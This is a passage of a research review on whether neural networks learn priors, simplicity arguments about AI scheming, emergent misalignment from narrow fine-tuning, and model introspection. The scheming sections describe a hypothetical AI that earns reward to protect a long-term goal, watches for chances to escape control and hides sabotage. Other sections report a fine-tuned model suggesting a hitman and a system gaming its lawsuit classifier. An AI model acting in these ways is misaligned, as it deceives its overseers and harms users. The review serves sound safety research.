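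*Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths, 2024) used the same method to teach a preference for short logical formulas, such as "green or triangle". In a classic experiment, people learned a category from nine objects and then classified 16. The meta-trained network's predictions correlated closely with people's answers (R² = 0.95) and the Bayesian model's (R² = 0.92). A network with random starting weights gave almost the same answer for every object, including the nine it had trained on, so it had evidently learned almost nothing in such a short training run. The comparison therefore shows that meta-training speeds up learning, but not necessarily that it improves generalisation.

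### A starting point is not a prior

*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) argues that MAML does not give the network a prior in the usual sense, because it provides a single starting hypothesis instead of a distribution over hypotheses. When McCoy and Griffiths train the network on a new language, they minimise the ordinary prediction loss, which contains no term for the prior.

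The difference matters when data are noisy. Suppose the correct weights in the small network are (4, 1), and it is trained on two examples. One correctly pairs (1, 1) with 5, and the other pairs (1, 0) with 4.2 because of a measurement error. Gradient descent fits both exactly and ends at (4.2, 0.8), wherever it starts. A Bayesian learner with a strong prior that the first weight exceeds the second by 3 would treat most of the deviation as noise and end near (4.04, 1.04).

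Well and colleagues also found that McCoy and Griffiths had trained their network on each new language for only 6 passes through the data when there were 10 strings, and 15 when there were 100. When Well and colleagues extended training to 55 passes, the network overfitted. Its loss on the training strings kept falling, but its loss on a million test strings rose. Two other training schedules gave similar results.

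They report overfitting on all 56 languages, although it is hard to see in languages whose test strings mostly repeat the training strings. For example, in the language of strings of a's whose length is a power of two, nearly 96% of the test strings were "a" or "aa", both of which the network had seen in training. Overfitting is easier to see in the language of all strings that start with a and end with b. Only 6 of its 13,717 different test strings were in the training set of 10 strings, and the network's test loss clearly rose.

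Stopping training early could work like a prior, because it favours solutions near the starting weights. Erin Grant and colleagues showed in 2018 that MAML can be interpreted this way, and McCoy and Griffiths cite their result. Well and colleagues object that the result holds only for linear regression under particular assumptions. They also argue that training for a fixed number of passes does not balance closeness to the starting weights against fit to the data. Even if the interpretation carried over to LSTMs, the resulting prior might not resemble the one McCoy and Griffiths sampled from.

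Finally, Well and colleagues criticise the F-score. In the data for the language aⁿbⁿ, short strings are more frequent than long ones, so the 25 most frequent strings are those with n from 1 to 25. A network can get a perfect score without being able to count past 25. They therefore tested whether the network predicts the end of the string at the right point for every n up to 1,000.

| Training strings | aⁿbⁿ: largest n in training | aⁿbⁿ: largest n with correct ending | aⁿbⁿcⁿ: largest n in training | aⁿbⁿcⁿ: largest n with correct ending |
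|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 51 | 8 | 21 |
| 100 | 9 | 39 | 11 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 38 | 20 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 42 | 27 | 66 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 45 | 30 | 82 |

After training on 1,000 strings of aⁿbⁿ, the network has a perfect F-score but predicts where the string ends correctly only up to n = 38. For longer strings, it predicts the end too early, and the error grows with n. Yang and Piantadosi's learner found the exact rule, which is correct for every n. LSTMs can represent this rule, so the architecture does not explain the failure.

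The results show that the network does not generalise like the Bayesian learner, at least for the one network tested, which was picked at random from the 40 that McCoy and Griffiths had published. But the table suggests that the starting weights contain something useful. After training on ten strings with n up to 4, the network counts correctly up to 51. With 1,000 strings it does worse, perhaps because the additional training moves it further from those weights.

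McCoy and Griffiths gave feedback on an earlier version of the critique. The disagreement is partly about terminology. Good starting weights do provide an inductive bias, the term McCoy and Griffiths use throughout their paper. But they also describe the result as a distilled Bayesian prior, which is a stronger claim.

Other methods are designed to learn a distribution instead of a single starting point. *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* introduces a way to learn a prior over weights from a collection of datasets. This would address the objection that one setting of the weights is not a prior, but the designer still would not have written down the prior over functions.

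### Mechanisms instead of priors

Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, propose a different explanation for why the starting weights help. They suggest that meta-training builds reusable mechanisms into the network, such as a counter, that are hard to find by gradient descent from random weights.

To test whether meta-training transfers a simplicity prior, researchers created 5,000 formal languages whose description lengths were spread evenly from 0 to 100. They meta-trained some LSTMs mostly on the simple languages and others mostly on the complex ones. If the prior transferred, the LSTMs trained on complex languages should have generalised worse. After seeing a, aa and aaa, for example, they might have preferred the rule "one, two or three a's" to the shorter rule "any number of a's". But both groups did about equally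 well, and much better than LSTMs with random starting weights.

Goodale and colleagues then meta-trained each LSTM on a single language, changing which symbols it used from one round to the next. A single language such as aⁿbⁿcⁿ could help as much as all 5,000, even though a prior that puts all its probability on one language should make any other very hard to learn. The benefit depended on what the language required the network to do. The rules for repeated ab (ab, abab, ababab) and aⁿbⁿ (ab, aabb, aaabbb) are similar in length, but only aⁿbⁿ requires counting. Languages that can be recognised with a fixed amount of memory, such as repeated ab, gave little or no benefit.

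GRUs are similar to LSTMs but cannot learn to count in the same way. They gained nothing from the same meta-training, as the mechanistic explanation predicts.

This explanation is plausible, but Goodale and colleagues did not look inside the networks for counters. Their "complex" languages were also only moderately complex, so a much stronger preference for complexity might have had an effect. Still, their experiment separates the two explanations better than the one in which McCoy and Griffiths removed operations, because a network that has never seen repetition would lack both a prior for it and a mechanism for it. Goodale and colleagues kept the same set of languages and changed how often the simple ones appeared, which made no difference.

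### Pretraining on generated data

A simpler approach is to pretrain a network on generated data in the ordinary way, then train it on the real task. McCoy and Griffiths tried this by combining their 25,000 languages into one dataset for next-word prediction, but this worked substantially worse than MAML. In the preprint, they argue that pretraining gives a network a head start on a task and changes its inductive bias only as a by-product, whereas meta-learning optimises how well the network learns new tasks.

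In work from 2020 and 2023, Isabel Papadimitriou and Dan Jurafsky found that networks learned natural language better after pretraining on formal languages or other structured data, such as music. Goodale and colleagues, who cite this work, suggest that reusable mechanisms may explain the improvement too. If so, the improvement isn't evidence that the networks adopted the prior the data came from.

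Grau-Moya and colleagues propose adding the output of random programs to existing training data. They acknowledge that this output need not resemble the tasks people want a model to do, whereas ordinary text does, because people write about things that matter to them.

Training on ordinary text may also have some of the effects of meta-learning. In *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, a network trained on many related tasks learned to combine familiar rules in new ways when it saw examples in its context, which ordinary training of its weights had failed to teach. Large language models trained on text showed the same ability. Text contains many kinds of tasks, so a model that learns to predict it may be learning to adapt to new ones. But no designer chose how often each task appears in the text, so nobody specified the resulting prior.

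### Which parts of a prior transfer

Training on samples can teach the common parts of a prior much more directly than the rare ones. In the earlier example with the string 01010101, a 10-bit program repeats 01 forever, and a 30-bit program switches to 1s after the fourth repetition. Grau-Moya and colleagues used 64 million sequences for each network. If a designer draws that many programs from the Solomonoff prior, the 10-bit program should appear about 62,500 times, but the 30-bit program will probably not appear, since its expected count is 0.06. The network learns from the data to expect the repetition, but the architecture and the optimiser determine how much probability it gives the 30-bit program. That probability matters because Solomonoff's guarantees depend on giving every program the right weight, including the rare ones.

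A network that adapts through its memory can learn the relative frequencies of common tasks. In the coin example, raising the share of two-headed coins from 10% to 50% should change the prediction after three heads from 73.5% to 94.4%. Grau-Moya and colleagues showed that networks trained on binary sequences can reproduce such predictions very accurately for sequences like those in training. Goodale and colleagues, who used MAML, found that changing the frequencies had no clear effect. This may be because MAML adapts to a new task by gradient descent on a loss that measures only fit to the data. A counter in the starting weights makes the data easier to fit, but the loss doesn't favor simple languages.

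Starting weights therefore seem to transfer mechanisms such as counters better than they transfer probabilities, if the architecture can support those mechanisms. Even then, the network may not apply them to much longer inputs, as the failures on aⁿbⁿ show. Memory-based networks also have trouble with length. For example, Grau-Moya and colleagues' transformers failed on sequences longer than those in training.

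Memory-based meta-learning comes fairly close to specifying a prior if the designer can sample the right tasks and expects new ones to resemble them. The designer then has to keep the weights fixed, because further training can change the prior the network has learned. Genewein and colleagues make this point about fine-tuning and add that it may also overfit to a narrow set of tasks. They cite experiments by Lampinen and colleagues in which language models often generalised more broadly from information in their context than from the same kind of information learned through fine-tuning.

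## Do simplicity arguments predict the goals a trained system acquires?

Two networks can produce the same outputs on every training example but different outputs on all other inputs. Similarly, if a trained system pursues goals, different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. Some researchers argue that a bias towards simplicity would then favour a simple goal over the one the designers intended.

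Suppose designers use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a numerical reward. They want a system to collect gold coins, and they reward every coin it collects within an episode, such as one round of a game. Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, distinguishes four kinds of system that could earn the full reward:

- one that wants what the designers rewarded, here gold coins within the episode
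- one that wants something that went along with the coins in training, such as shiny objects
- one that wants the reward itself
- one that wants something beyond the episode, such as as much gold as possible for all time, and collects coins now so that the designers leave its goal alone and it can gain power later.

He calls the last kind a schemer.

### The argument from simplicity

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, presented a version of the argument in 2022. Going by Carlsmith's account, it has five steps:

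1. Training favours simpler algorithms among those that earn the same reward.
2. A system consists of a world model (its knowledge of how things work), a planning procedure and a goal. The first two are the same in all the candidates, so only the goals differ in complexity.
3. A system that understands its training can earn full reward in the service of almost any long-term goal.
4. With so many goals available, some are probably simpler than the intended one, especially if the intended one is as complicated as "act in accordance with human values".
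5. Training therefore favours schemers.

The first step depends on the measure of simplicity. Hubinger uses the length of the program that would result from rewriting the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. Carlsmith calls this re-writing simplicity but mostly works with parameter simplicity, which is roughly the number of weights the network uses for the algorithm. Parameter simplicity does not require a choice of programming language. It also helps explain why training would favour simple algorithms, since they leave weights free for other computations that increase reward.

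A preference for simple functions may not extend to goals. A learner that prefers simple theories does well because patterns in the world tend to be simple. But as Carlsmith notes, there is no true goal for a learner to discover, so a preference for simple goals would not improve its predictions. This objection is weaker if the preference comes from the parameter-function map, as it seems to in small networks, because the preference then exists before training and need not be useful. However, the experiments on small networks measured functions, not goals.

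The second step is also doubtful, because a schemer has to work out why it should earn reward and when it should stop, and this reasoning may need weights of its own.

### How much a simpler goal would save

To test the fourth step, Carlsmith estimates how many weights a simple goal could save. Suppose a model with a trillion weights uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complicated as honesty, and has at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then averages at most about a million weights. A schemer whose goal needed only one weight would save 999,999, or about a millionth of the model.

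The real saving should be smaller, because a schemer also needs the concept of honesty to predict what its designers will reward. Its goal could then be a pointer, an instruction to pursue a concept the network already stores elsewhere. If the model has 2^50 concepts (about 10^15), a 50-bit address can pick out any of them. If each bit takes one weight and the intended goal's address is of average length, a schemer would save at most 50 weights, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

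A saving of 50 bits is negligible only if the bias towards simplicity is weak. Under a prior like Solomonoff's, each additional bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so 50 bits mean odds of about 10^15 to one, however large the rest of the model is. Carlsmith does not assume that training selects models in proportion to their simplicity. He may be right, but his conclusion then depends on the strength of the bias, which nobody knows for large models.

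A simplicity bias that strong would also favour the simplest long-term goal of all, whatever the training was about. If that goal were "maximise hydrogen", a system trained only to collect coins would still acquire it. Carlsmith finds this implausible and expects a system's goals to have some connection with its training. Concepts that matter in training may become easier to point to, but this would also apply to the intended goal and the reward, since both matter a great deal in training.

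A strong simplicity bias would also weaken the motive for scheming. If a system expected training to keep simplifying its goal, earning reward would not protect its current goal.

### What scheming costs

A schemer also needs to do extra reasoning. It has to work out that earning reward serves its goal, keep checking whether it can escape human control, and hide any sabotage of its designers' work in the meantime. Carlsmith considers a network with 1,000 layers that can perform at most 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If deciding to earn reward takes ten steps, it uses about 0.1% of the computation. He earlier estimated that the simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of the weights, so he concludes that the extra reasoning probably outweighs this saving.

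The two percentages measure different resources, so comparing them shows little without a way to convert between computation and weights. Carlsmith calls his calculation hazy and notes that a model might do the extra reasoning in parallel with other work or remember the conclusion. Both effects may also be too small to matter. The point at which the designers stop training, or the amount of space they give the model for written notes, could easily make a bigger difference.

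Designers could put scheming at a greater disadvantage by limiting the computation a model may use, though this would probably also make the model worse at its real tasks.

Carlsmith finds none of these arguments very forceful. He takes more seriously a looser argument that training could produce a schemer in many ways, so without further evidence the possibility deserves substantial weight.

### Counting goals

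Arguments of this type are called counting arguments. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) describes the general form: if there are many more Xs than Ys, and no strong reason to expect a Y, we will probably get an X. The strict version for goals has three steps:

1. Many goals would lead a system to scheme, but only a few specific goals would lead it to earn full reward without scheming.
2. We have no reason to think that training prefers those few.
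3. Training will therefore probably produce a schemer.

Nora Belrose and Quentin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply to the counting argument with a parallel one whose conclusion is false. In one experiment, a network learned to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 examples. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers, so 19,999^99,999,008 functions fit the examples. Almost all of these functions give wrong answers to nearly all the remaining problems. If counting were a good guide, the network should only have memorised its examples, but it generalised.

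Researchers can find networks that fail in this way. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to fit the training data and fail on other data. These networks got less than 53% of test cases right, when guessing would get 50%. Ordinary training produced a network that had nearby weights and got 98.5% right.

Belrose and Pope object to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to all possibilities when we know of no reason to favour any of them. The no-free-lunch theorem similarly gives all problems equal weight. The principle gives different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities. If we apply it to a die's orientations instead of its faces, for example, it implies that thrown dice would often come to rest on a corner. Having rejected the principle, Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming arises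 spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

Commenters on the essay replied that the parallel argument counts functions when it should count settings of the weights. Many more settings compute a simple function than a complicated one, so a count of settings correctly predicts that networks generalise. One commenter added that counting and simplicity are two versions of the same argument. For example, a specification could consist of only "the goal is" and take the next word from whatever is in memory. It would be shorter than one that ends in "helpfulness", and it could produce any of the many goals on the list.

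This reply justifies the method without establishing the conclusion. If some goals are more probable than others, counting them is not enough, and defenders of the argument have to show that unwanted goals have more total probability than wanted ones. One defender said this is true under every reasonable measure but gave no calculation.

A critic in the same discussion cited an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained a system on a video game where a coin always lay at the right-hand edge of the level. The system learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training rounds fixed this, although countless stranger goals would also have fitted those rounds. Another commenter replied that such systems are far from being able to scheme. If so, the experiment is evidence about the second kind of system on Carlsmith's list, but not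 about schemers.

Belrose and Pope also argue that the known biases of networks count against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, while a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could escape. But a function that behaves unusually only on rare inputs can have very low average sensitivity, as with the earlier random list of a thousand strings. If opportunities to escape are equally rare, this bias may do little to prevent scheming.

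Belrose and Pope also object that a network may have no separate goal to count. Training a whole network for one task usually works better than assembling it from reusable parts, so they do not expect one part to hold the goal and another to pursue it. Even a system with an explicit objective might not pursue it in any general way. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, it might tell the staff to keep cleaning the room and never operate. The system would have exploited a flaw in the classifier without scheming to prevent lawsuits. They regard a goal as a convenient description of behaviour and think researchers should study the behaviour directly.

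### Why behaviour does not reveal a goal

Even if goals are descriptions of behaviour, choosing the simplest description that fits a system's behaviour does not reliably identify its goal. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) shows why. The paper is about human preferences, but its proof uses nothing specific to people.

They divide an agent into a reward function R, which gives each action in each situation a value from −1 to 1, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all of the agent's mistakes. Together they produce the agent's policy π, the complete list of what it does in every situation:

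p(R) = π.

Suppose a man buys a lottery ticket every week. We might say that he wants money and misjudges the odds. Three other descriptions fit his behaviour just as well:

- He wants nothing, and his planner produces the same behaviour for any reward function.
- He wants to do exactly what he does. Every action he takes has reward 1, every other action has reward 0, and he plans perfectly.
- He wants to avoid everything he does. Every action he takes has reward −1, every other action has reward 0, and he always picks the worst option.

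These descriptions are absurd, but Mindermann and Armstrong proved that a simplicity prior cannot rule them out:

1. Any description that fits the behaviour also generates the policy, by applying its planner to its reward function.
2. From the policy, a short program can construct each of the three absurd descriptions.
3. If these operations take at most c bits, an absurd description is at most c bits longer than the simplest description that fits.

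Reversing both the reward function and the planner's response to it also leaves behaviour unchanged and adds only a few bits to the description. We therefore cannot use simplicity to determine whether the man wants to win money or lose it.

Like any claim about program length, the proof depends on the choice of language. Mindermann and Armstrong assume a reasonable one, in which the operations they use are short. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that the right description is much more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the exact strength of every human bias, including how an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

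People nevertheless often agree about what others want. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as rational, and that they cannot have learned these assumptions from observation alone.

The theorem limits what an observer can infer from behaviour, but it does not limit what training can produce. All the descriptions predict the same behaviour as long as the agent stays the same, but they disagree about what happens if it becomes a better planner. The lottery player would then stop buying tickets if he wants money, but carry on if he wants to do exactly what he does now. Even with a simplicity prior, we therefore cannot infer from good behaviour in today's systems how more capable systems with the same goals would behave. Examining a network's internal workings could help, because the theorem covers only inferences from behaviour.

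### Emergent misalignment

Experiments can avoid some of these problems by testing how a model generalises when its training data fit both a narrow rule and a broad one. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and no explanation. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as telling a user who was tired of her husband to consider hiring a hitman.

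On selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. In the usual test, another language model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. According to *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

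The insecure code alone does not explain the effect, because the same code did not cause similar misbehaviour when users in the training data had explicitly asked for insecure code, for example for teaching. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model generalises from the intent behind the answers. They also found the effect in a model that had only been pretrained, so the effect does not depend on later training for helpfulness and harmlessness.

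In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in models with as few as half a billion weights. They also produced it by training a single rank-1 adapter, a small set of added weights that can change a layer's output in only one direction.

### Is the general solution easier to learn?

In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, the same group (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) investigated why training produces the broad behaviour. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice and tried to make it give bad advice only about medicine. Adding good advice on other subjects did not work. The model still became broadly misaligned when a sixth of the data was bad advice, and it learned hardly anything when the share was much smaller.

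They succeeded by training with a penalty on the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' answers on subjects other than medicine.

| Training data and objective | Bad answers to medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | About 60% | About 40% |
| Bad medical advice diluted 1:12 with good advice on other subjects | Below 5% | 0% |
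| Bad medical advice with the KL penalty | Up to 65% | 0% |

The model can therefore represent the narrow solution, but ordinary fine-tuning does not find it. To explain this, the researchers compared the two solutions in three ways.

They measured efficiency, the ability to reach a low loss with small changes to the model, by scaling the changes learned in fine-tuning to different sizes. The narrow solution usually needed larger changes to reach its lowest loss on the medical data, and that loss was still higher than the general solution's.

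They measured stability by adding noise to the learned weights x:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) × x + ε × y,

where y is random and perpendicular to x. With ε = 0.1, for instance, 99.5% of x remains. The narrow solution got worse faster than the general one as the noise increased.

Finally, they removed the KL penalty from a model that had learned the narrow solution and continued training. The model went back to the general solution and became broadly misaligned.

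If small changes to the weights count as simple, the general solution is the simpler one. But the general solution also fits the training data better, so this is not a clean test of simplicity bias. One of the researchers suggested in the comments that it fits better because a narrow solution needs a filter to recognise medical questions, and the loss heavily penalises the cases the filter misses.

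Suppose the general solution gives every bad answer in the training data a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 1 bit each. The narrow solution gives 95% of them a probability of 0.9, but gives the 5% that its filter misses a probability of only one in a billion. Its average loss is higher, at about 1.6 bits, although it does better on nearly every question. A commenter objected that language models are very good at recognising medical questions, so the filter should rarely fail. The researchers had not yet tested the explanation.

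The general solution is probably easy to learn because of what the model learned in pretraining. If the model already has a broad concept of bad behaviour, fine-tuning only needs to activate it, much as a goal in Carlsmith's example only needs to point to an existing concept. The narrow solution might be easier for a model without that concept. The preference for the general solution would then depend on the learned prior as well as on gradient descent. The researchers say they do not know why pretraining produces such a broad concept.

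### How general is the general solution?

More recent work suggests that the misbehaviour is less general than it first appeared. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested fine-tuned models on 822 prompts. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the original model's internal representation of each prompt was from the average for the training data. The closer a prompt was to that average, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers to it were. The average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the original models. The −0.73 figure somewhat overstates the relationship because it uses the best-performing layer of each model.

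The format of the training data also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Misalignment fell by 52.5% on average.

Li and colleagues also argue that a single concept of bad behaviour does not explain misalignment in all these models. Soligo, Turner and colleagues had found that models trained on different harmful datasets develop similar internal representations of misalignment. Li and colleagues confirmed this for medical and financial advice, where the directions representing misalignment had a similarity of 0.77 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). But between medical advice and insecure code, the similarity was −0.04, and removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice even made that model more misaligned.

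Other results raise doubts about the measurements. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but that this was largely because the answers differed in length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, further training could repeatedly misalign and realign the models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compared eight models and 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways.

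The basic effect is well established, since several groups have reproduced it with different models and data. Designers therefore cannot assume that fine-tuning on a narrow task will have narrow effects. The effect is much weaker evidence about goals. Betley and colleagues describe the misbehaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal, although their models were more willing to deceive. The training data also rewarded bad behaviour, whereas the argument about schemers concerns systems that behave well in training for the wrong reasons. A direct test would need a model that can see how earning reward now would serve a later goal, and a way to identify the model's goal other than by its behaviour in training.

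## What shapes the self-reflection that trained systems show today?

If behaviour in training does not reveal a system's goal, we could ask the system about itself or look inside it for signs of what it represents about itself. Both approaches depend on self-reflection, which covers three abilities:

- checking one's own reasoning, as when a model finds a slip in its arithmetic and starts again
- reporting one's own states and dispositions, as when a model correctly predicts that it would refuse a request
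- recognising one's own situation, as when a model identifies a conversation as a safety test.

The language models described here acquired these abilities through training. Developers influenced the abilities through their choice of data and rewards, but nobody programmed them in.

### Checking one's own reasoning

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check whether an answer is correct. Developers can therefore use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers without specifying how the model should reach them. Models trained this way often write "wait" and go back over their earlier steps, although the reward depends only on the answer.

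The same reward does not produce checking in every model. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) trained two models with about three billion weights each, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, to play Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores and received identical training, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only 30%.

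Even before this training, Qwen verified intermediate results and abandoned failing approaches much more often than Llama did. This difference matters because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that occurs in successful attempts. Gandhi and colleagues sampled four attempts per puzzle. At that rate, a model that backtracks in 20% of its attempts will backtrack at least once on 59% of puzzles, while a model that backtracks in 0.1% of its attempts will do so on only 0.4% of puzzles, leaving almost no backtracking for training to reinforce.

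To test this explanation, they first fine-tuned Llama on worked examples that contained backtracking and other useful habits. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama did as well as Qwen or better. Examples with wrong answers worked as well if they showed the same habits. Llama stayed at about 30 to 35% when the examples had no reasoning, or had meaningless filler of the same length, so longer answers alone do not explain the gain. When the examples contained four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking but weakened setting subgoals and working backwards from the target.

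Ordinary text could also supply the habits. Gandhi and colleagues selected mathematical web pages that contained them, had a larger Qwen model rewrite the pages as questions with reasoning and answers, and continued Llama's pretraining on the result. Llama again matched Qwen after reinforcement learning. A control set of pages with few such habits, rewritten by the same model in the same format, helped little. As with pretraining on formal languages, the benefit seems to come from a reusable procedure in the data. Gandhi and colleagues tested only small models on one game, and they expect other habits to help on other tasks.

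A designer can also specify part of the procedure. *Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) trained models to output a special backtracking symbol. On the arithmetic task Countdown, this improved accuracy by about 40% for a Llama model with one billion weights and by over 30% for one with three billion, compared with ordinarily fine-tuned models that always chose the most probable next word. The designers chose the symbol and what it does, but the models had to learn when to use it. The larger model learned this less well, because it did the arithmetic more accurately but failed to reach the target.

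### Reflection before reinforcement learning

Base models, which have only been pretrained, can reconsider their own reasoning. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, compared Qwen2.5-1.5B with a version that other developers had fine-tuned on a reasoning model's output. On a set of mathematics problems, the base model reconsidered its reasoning in 0.6% of cases, while the fine-tuned model did so in almost all of them. When the researchers gave the base model the fine-tuned model's reasoning up to the point where it had written "wait", the base model continued with a reflection in 18.6% of cases.

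In both models, internal activity just before a reflection differed from activity at similar points without one. Zhu and colleagues averaged each kind of activity and subtracted one average from the other. Adding the resulting vector to a model's activity increased reflection and raised accuracy by up to 12%. Suppressing it shortened answers by over 32% with little loss of accuracy.

This shows that pretraining gives a model some representation of where reflection belongs. However, the base model was continuing text in the fine-tuned model's style, so it may have written "wait" without detecting an error, because such text usually contains the word.

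*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) used a test in which the model also had to correct a mistake. The test covered 40 versions of the OLMo-2 models, saved at different stages of pretraining, and used questions that every version of the same size had answered wrongly. Each version received its own faulty reasoning with "Wait," added at the end and had to continue from there. Across six datasets, 154 of the 240 combinations of version and dataset contained at least one case of self-reflection. The number rose to 231 when the faulty reasoning came from another source.

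One success per dataset is a lenient criterion, because some datasets had hundreds of questions. Essential AI also counted any correct answer as reflection, even if the model never mentioned the error, so a lucky second attempt would qualify. Accuracy rose with pretraining compute (the average correlation with log compute was 0.76), but better models solve more problems anyway. The models explicitly acknowledged errors more often as pretraining continued, which is stronger evidence of reflection.

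### Does more reflection correct more mistakes?

*First Try Matters* (2025) casts doubt on how much of this written reflection is real checking. Fine-tuning models on examples with more reflection improved their first answers but did little to improve their ability to correct wrong ones.

The researchers then varied the kind of reflection. They took 6,000 mathematics problems, each with two worked solutions, one that corrected a wrong answer and one that only confirmed a right answer. From these they built five training sets, with the share of correcting solutions ranging from 0% to 100%. The models trained on more corrections were no more likely to replace a wrong answer with a right one.

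This does not contradict Gandhi and colleagues, who used their examples to prepare models for reinforcement learning. Examples of backtracking can make a model backtrack often enough for a reward to strengthen the behavior, even if copying the examples does not teach the model to find its own errors. In that case, counting phrases such as "let me check" is a poor way to measure checking, and it can also miss checks that the model does not announce. Late in its training on Countdown, Qwen stopped commenting on its attempts and tried one combination after another until it found the answer.

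### Telling self-reports from imitation

Self-reports raise a similar doubt. Human writing is full of descriptions of thoughts and feelings, and a model trained on it can produce convincing descriptions of its own states whether or not they are true. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions that a report must meet to count as introspective:

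1. It is accurate.
2. It depends causally on the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different report.
3. This influence is internal, so the model does not infer its state from text it has already written.
4. The model represents the fact that it is in this state before it reports it, and does not merely turn an impulse to write a word into that word.

A model that describes itself as a transformer-based language model meets the first condition, but it does not meet the second if it learned that description in training rather than by examining itself.

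One way to control for imitation is to compare a model's knowledge of itself with what another model can learn about it. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the same data could predict it. If the data had been the first model's only source of information, the second should have done equally well. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too.

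Lindsey also cites earlier work in which models identified tendencies they had acquired in training. Most of these studies did not examine the models' internal activity, so they do not show how the models' reports relate to it.

### Injected concepts

Lindsey tested this relation in several of Anthropic's Claude models by changing their internal activity directly. He obtained a vector for the word "dust" by recording the model's activity just before it answered "Tell me about dust" and subtracting the average activity for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its mind, added the vector to its activity, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

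An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and identified the concept correctly. The order matters because the vector for "dust" might push the model to write "dust", but that alone would not make it report an injected thought first.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The actual false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3%, but that is far below 20%.

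The reports failed in the other 80% or so of injection trials. With a weak injection, the model usually denied detecting anything. In one case, it denied detecting a thought and then added that the ocean remained calm, although "ocean" was the injected concept. With a very strong injection, the model became preoccupied with the concept or produced garbled text.

Lindsey checked several other explanations. The injections did not make the model answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. Random vectors had an effect only at greater strength, and even then the model reported a thought in just 9 of 100 trials. But the results depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested it had recognised the injected concept. In the later study *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the prompt states that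 half of the trials are controls, so a model that always answered "yes" would be wrong half the time.

These experiments provide good evidence that some reports depend on internal states. Lindsey acknowledges that the evidence for the fourth condition is indirect, and warns that the details in an otherwise correct report may be invented. For example, the experiment could not confirm the model's description of an injected concept as overly intense.

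In another test, Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. But when he also injected the vector for "bread" into the model's activity before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its report about its intention therefore depended on its earlier internal activity, and someone with access to that activity could make the report false.

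Post-training, the stage in which developers turn a base model into an assistant, had a large effect. No base model Lindsey tested identified injected thoughts more often than it raised false alarms. Some older assistant models tended to refuse the task, and versions trained to avoid refusals did better, though some of those also raised many false alarms. A developer can therefore unintentionally change how much introspection a model shows by changing how readily it refuses requests.

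### Words a model is ready to use

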